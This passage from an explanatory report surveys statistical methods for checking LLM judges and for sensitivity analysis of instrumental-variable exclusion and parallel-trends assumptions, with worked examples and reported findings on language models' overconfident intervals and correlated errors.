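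High agreement alone does not guarantee any saving. Suppose experts accept 90 percent of claims, and a judge accepts 90 percent at random. They agree on 82 percent of claims, but the correlation ρ between their verdicts is zero.

Correcting a known bias without expert labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted judges' rankings for the length of the answers. This helped on a dataset where length had nothing to do with quality. On Nectar, where the reference ranking favors longer answers, the adjusted rankings recovered 52 percent of the top two answers, down from 58 percent. A researcher needs some expert labels to find out which case applies.

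### When experts reasonably differ

So far, each claim has had one expert verdict that counts as correct. But an economist may think that "valid" and "invalid" are both defensible answers for an instrument, and a survey that allows only one answer doesn't record that view.

Suppose 30 percent of economists think only "valid" is a reasonable verdict on an instrument, 20 percent think only "invalid" is, and 50 percent think both are. If four in five of that last group answer "invalid" in a survey, 40 percent of all answers will be "valid" (30 + 10). If four in five answer "valid", the share will be 70 percent (30 + 40). The majority verdict changes even though nobody's opinion of the instrument does. In both cases, 80 percent of economists consider "valid" reasonable.

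Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that raters' underlying opinions can't be recovered from single answers unless raters have an option to say that both answers are reasonable. They recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models. When more than one answer was reasonable, people and models often chose differently. Judges selected for their agreement with single answers performed up to 30 percent worse than judges selected using the fuller ratings.

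Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because it treats the human label as correct. The corrected rate of 45 percent might have been 60 percent if the experts had resolved their doubts the other way, and the standard error does not reflect this uncertainty.

### When the labeled claims are not typical

Experts may also label an unrepresentative sample, for example by answering mainly about instruments they know. Suppose 80 percent of all candidates are new and 20 percent are familiar, but the experts label 20 new ones and 80 familiar ones. The judge accepts 60 percent of both kinds. The experts accept 60 percent of the familiar ones and 35 percent of the new ones.

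| | Familiar | New | Experts' overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Labeled candidates | 80% | 20% | 55% |

The simple correction gives 60 − (60 − 55) = 55 percent, which is 15 points too high. One remedy is to weight each labeled new instrument by 4 and each labeled familiar one by 1/4, so that the sample has the same mix of instruments as the full set of candidates. Another is to build a model that predicts the experts' verdict from the type of instrument and the judge's verdict, then average its predictions over all candidates.

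Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts with the average prediction for all candidates and adds the reweighted average of the prediction errors on the labeled ones. Suppose the model is poor and predicts 50 percent for every instrument. It is 10 points too low for familiar ones and 15 too high for new ones, so with the right weights the estimate is

50 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = 40 percent

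If instead the predictions are right for each kind, the errors average zero and the estimate is 40 percent whatever the weights are. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because only one of the two parts, the predictions or the weights, has to be right.

The method still needs enough labels from the neglected group. Here the estimate depends mostly on 20 new instruments, and the uneven weights make the 100 labels about as informative as 31 equally weighted ones. The method also fails if the experts chose what to label for a reason that neither part of the method takes into account. Suppose they skipped the instruments they found hardest to assess, and nobody recorded the difficulty. The analysis then has to assume that skipped and labeled instruments with the same recorded features are alike. This assumption is also untestable and has the same form as the assumption of no unmeasured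 confounding.

### Limiting how far a bias can move the scores

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee that needs no expert labels. They measure how much a judge's scores change when an irrelevant feature changes, such as the formatting of an answer. They then pull all the scores toward a central value and add random noise, so that

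P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

Adding noise to a judge's scores can guarantee that altering one item in a set will move the adjusted scores by more than τ with a probability of at most δ. This requires the typical change Δ, measured before the noise is added, to be smaller than τ/√(2/δ). With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be below 0.035, and a more sensitive judge's scores have to be compressed until they meet this limit. On a benchmark of 500 chatbot questions, the adjusted scores of four judges kept a correlation of 61 to 99 percent with the original rankings.

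The published formulas let the user make the noise as small as they like, so the guarantee comes from the compression. Giving every item the same score would satisfy it perfectly. The guarantee also covers only the items and kinds of alteration that the researcher tested, or others with no larger effect. Feuer and colleagues define the ideal judgment as the one the judge would give without the bias, and they write that it is "not necessarily correct". A bias-bounded judge of exclusion would give nearly the same score however an argument was formatted, but it could still overlook the employers who move to college towns.

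### Letting a judge overrule a majority only with evidence

A pipeline can also restrict what a judge may decide. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested a rule that defaults to the most common answer from several small models. The judge's preferred answer replaces the default only if it appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the default does not. If neither appears, the pipeline uses a separately derived answer that does.

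On 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the majority answer was right 46 times, the judge's choice 47 times and the rule's choice 52 times. The rule's gain over the majority is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its gain over the judge falls just short (p = 0.06). On 500 arithmetic problems, they were right 279, 284 and 291 times respectively. For arithmetic, the rule returns an independently checked solution whenever one is available, regardless of the judge's preference, so that result has little to do with restraining the judge.

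Limiting the judge's authority matters most when the judge is bad. In a separate set of 30 questions, the judge with full authority was right on 3 and the majority was right on 6. These counts are very small, and the judge had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might benefit less from the rule or even do worse with it. The rule also rejects correct answers that the documents express in other words. ARGUS had a similar weakness, often abstaining because its search had missed the evidence.

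Requiring a word-for-word quotation would be too weak a test for exclusion, because papers that use an instrument nearly always assert that it is valid. A stricter rule could require the quotation to report a result, such as the instrument's effect on people whose treatment it could not change. Few instruments come with such a result, so the default would usually apply.

### How large a violation would matter

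With all of these methods, the judge is still asked whether the assumption holds. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) notes that exclusion is rarely exact, and instead examines how large a direct effect would have to be for a result to lose significance or change sign.

In the schooling example, the instrument estimate is 0.75, or $750 for each year of schooling, and growing up near a college adds π = 0.2 years. If the direct effect of a nearby college is γ, the effect of schooling is

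0.75 − γ/0.2

Suppose a researcher assumes that γ is between $0 and $50 a year. The effect of schooling is then between $500 and $750. Sampling error widens this range. With a standard error of $50, the 95 percent confidence interval is $402 to $598 at the lower end and $652 to $848 at the upper end, so a cautious researcher would report $402 to $848. A range calculated this way contains the true effect at least 95 percent of the time if γ really is between $0 and $50 and the other assumptions hold.

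The calculation can also be reversed to find how large a direct effect would undermine the estimate. The estimate would fall to zero if γ were 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so that the direct effect explained the whole $150 earnings gap. It would lose statistical significance if the direct effect were about $130. Economists can argue about whether a nearby college could raise earnings by $130 a year through routes other than schooling. That question is more manageable than whether the direct effect is exactly zero.

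*Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) develops practical methods of this kind and applies them to the returns to schooling, among other cases. The range for γ still has to come from outside the main analysis. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) estimates it from a group whose treatment does not respond to the instrument. If having a college nearby were associated with $30 more in earnings in such a group, with a 95 percent interval of $10 to $50, the estimated effect of schooling would lie between $500 and $700. This assumes that the direct effect is the same in that group as in everyone else.

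In *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) present a method that allows the treatment to affect people differently, which they say most earlier methods do not. They applied it to a study of whether a film's early audiences attract later ones, which used weather as an instrument for opening-weekend attendance. The effect was positive if the instrument was valid, but fairly small violations were enough to undermine that conclusion. For a given violation of exclusion, *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives the narrowest possible bounds on the effect among people whose treatment the instrument changes.

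### The same approach for parallel trends

To assess violations of parallel trends, Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, limit how far the groups could have drifted apart after the treatment based on how far they drifted apart before it. In the example of the two provinces, emissions fell by 10 and 4 percent, so the estimated effect is −6 points. Suppose that in the year before the carbon price, emissions in the first province had already fallen by 2 points more than in the second. If the drift afterwards was at most half as large, the effect lies between −7 and −5. Ignoring sampling error, we can still conclude that the policy reduced emissions as long as the later drift was less than three times the earlier one.

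Published results can be much more fragile. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applies the method to activity on Reddit. The estimated effect on daily comments stays statistically significant only if the later drift is at most 0.3 times the largest earlier drift. The limit is 0.5 for the effect on the number of people commenting.

The yardstick is reliable only if the future resembles the past. A new competitor or a recession could cause a larger drift than any before. The earlier drift may also reflect firms that cut emissions early because they expected the policy. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) allows for both drift and anticipation. If anticipation accounted for up to 1 of the 2 points, the range in the example becomes −7.5 to −5.

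A researcher who finds fixed limits too crude can instead state, before looking at the data, how probable violations of each size are. This probability distribution is called a prior, and *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) proposes using one.

### Asking a language model how large the violation could be

A language model could supply the range or the prior for an instrument's direct effect. Researchers have tested models on related tasks, but apparently not yet on this one.

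Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, come closest. They asked four models about unmeasured confounding in four medical studies with 11 estimated effects. The models first calculated the E-value, which is how strongly a confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

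RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

One study found that a group of industrial pollutants multiplied the risk of high blood pressure by 2.41, which gives an E-value of 4.25. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all 11 values correctly, and DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23.

The models then chose "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to describe whether confounding explained each result. DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time, while the answers of the first three models followed the E-values. Xiang and colleagues find this pattern in the first three encouraging, but it could also mean that those models made little use of the subject matter. All 11 of Claude's answers fit a simple rule: "unlikely" for E-values above 3.6, "highly likely" below 1.4 and "possibly" in between. Yet an E-value of 1.9 could be reassuring in one study and worrying in another, depending on which confounders exist.

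When models give ranges, the ranges are usually too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning did not consistently help. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so 63 percent of the time.

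One cause may be that models often give a default figure for their uncertainty. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) asked a model to predict correlations between variables and give a standard deviation for each prediction. The model gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74 percent of 2,096 cases, and its 95 percent intervals contained 49 percent of the observed correlations. A prior built from the model's token probabilities raised this to 89 percent. Newer models may be better calibrated, since the 80 percent ranges from most of the models in Vivalt's study contained the result about 80 percent of the time.

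A model's overconfidence can be corrected if some answers are known. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which compares the model's errors on known cases with the widths of its stated intervals. It then widens the intervals for new cases accordingly. Suppose a model estimates a direct effect of $20 with an interval of $0 to $40, and 95 percent of its errors on known cases are at most twice the width of the stated interval. The corrected interval extends $80 (twice the $40 width) on either side of $20, from −$60 to $100. In the schooling example, this widens the range for the effect of schooling from $550–$750 to $250–$1,050. The correction is valid only if the known cases resemble the new ones, and researchers have measured the direct effects of few instruments.

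### Why the data cannot correct a bad prior about exclusion

In ordinary regression, a poor prior does limited damage because the data can contradict it. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) used language models' predictions of regression coefficients as priors for samples as small as 20 observations. Across 18 external problems, the predictions helped on six and hurt on four. The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable, but using the data to set the prior's weight cut the harm from a wrong prior to a quarter of that under a standard alternative. *OpenEstimate* (2025) similarly found that priors from six leading models were about as useful as five observations.

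This safeguard is unavailable for the exclusion restriction. In the linear model, the data identify only the sum β + γ/π, so they provide no basis for preferring a prior that puts γ near zero over one that puts it near $50. Any error the language model makes about γ, divided by π, passes into the estimate of β.

Averaging several answers from language models doesn't improve accuracy much. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and models from two companies, and that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Twenty estimates whose errors correlate at 0.95 carry as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05 independent ones. A researcher who treated them as independent would report a standard error less than a quarter of the right size.

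Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report how a variable relates to the outcome on its own, rather than with the other variables held fixed. This mistake would be serious for an instrument. Asked for the direct effect of a nearby college on earnings, a model might give the whole $150 gap instead of the part that does not come through schooling. Correcting the estimate with that figure would give 0.75 − 0.15/0.2 = 0, and the same would happen with any instrument, valid or not. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), a benchmark for eliciting causal coefficients from language models, warns against using its models' figures for real decisions in healthcare.

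The $130 threshold in the schooling example does not depend on anyone's prior. If a researcher reports it next to a model's range, readers who distrust the model can instead compare the threshold with their own view of how much a nearby college could matter.
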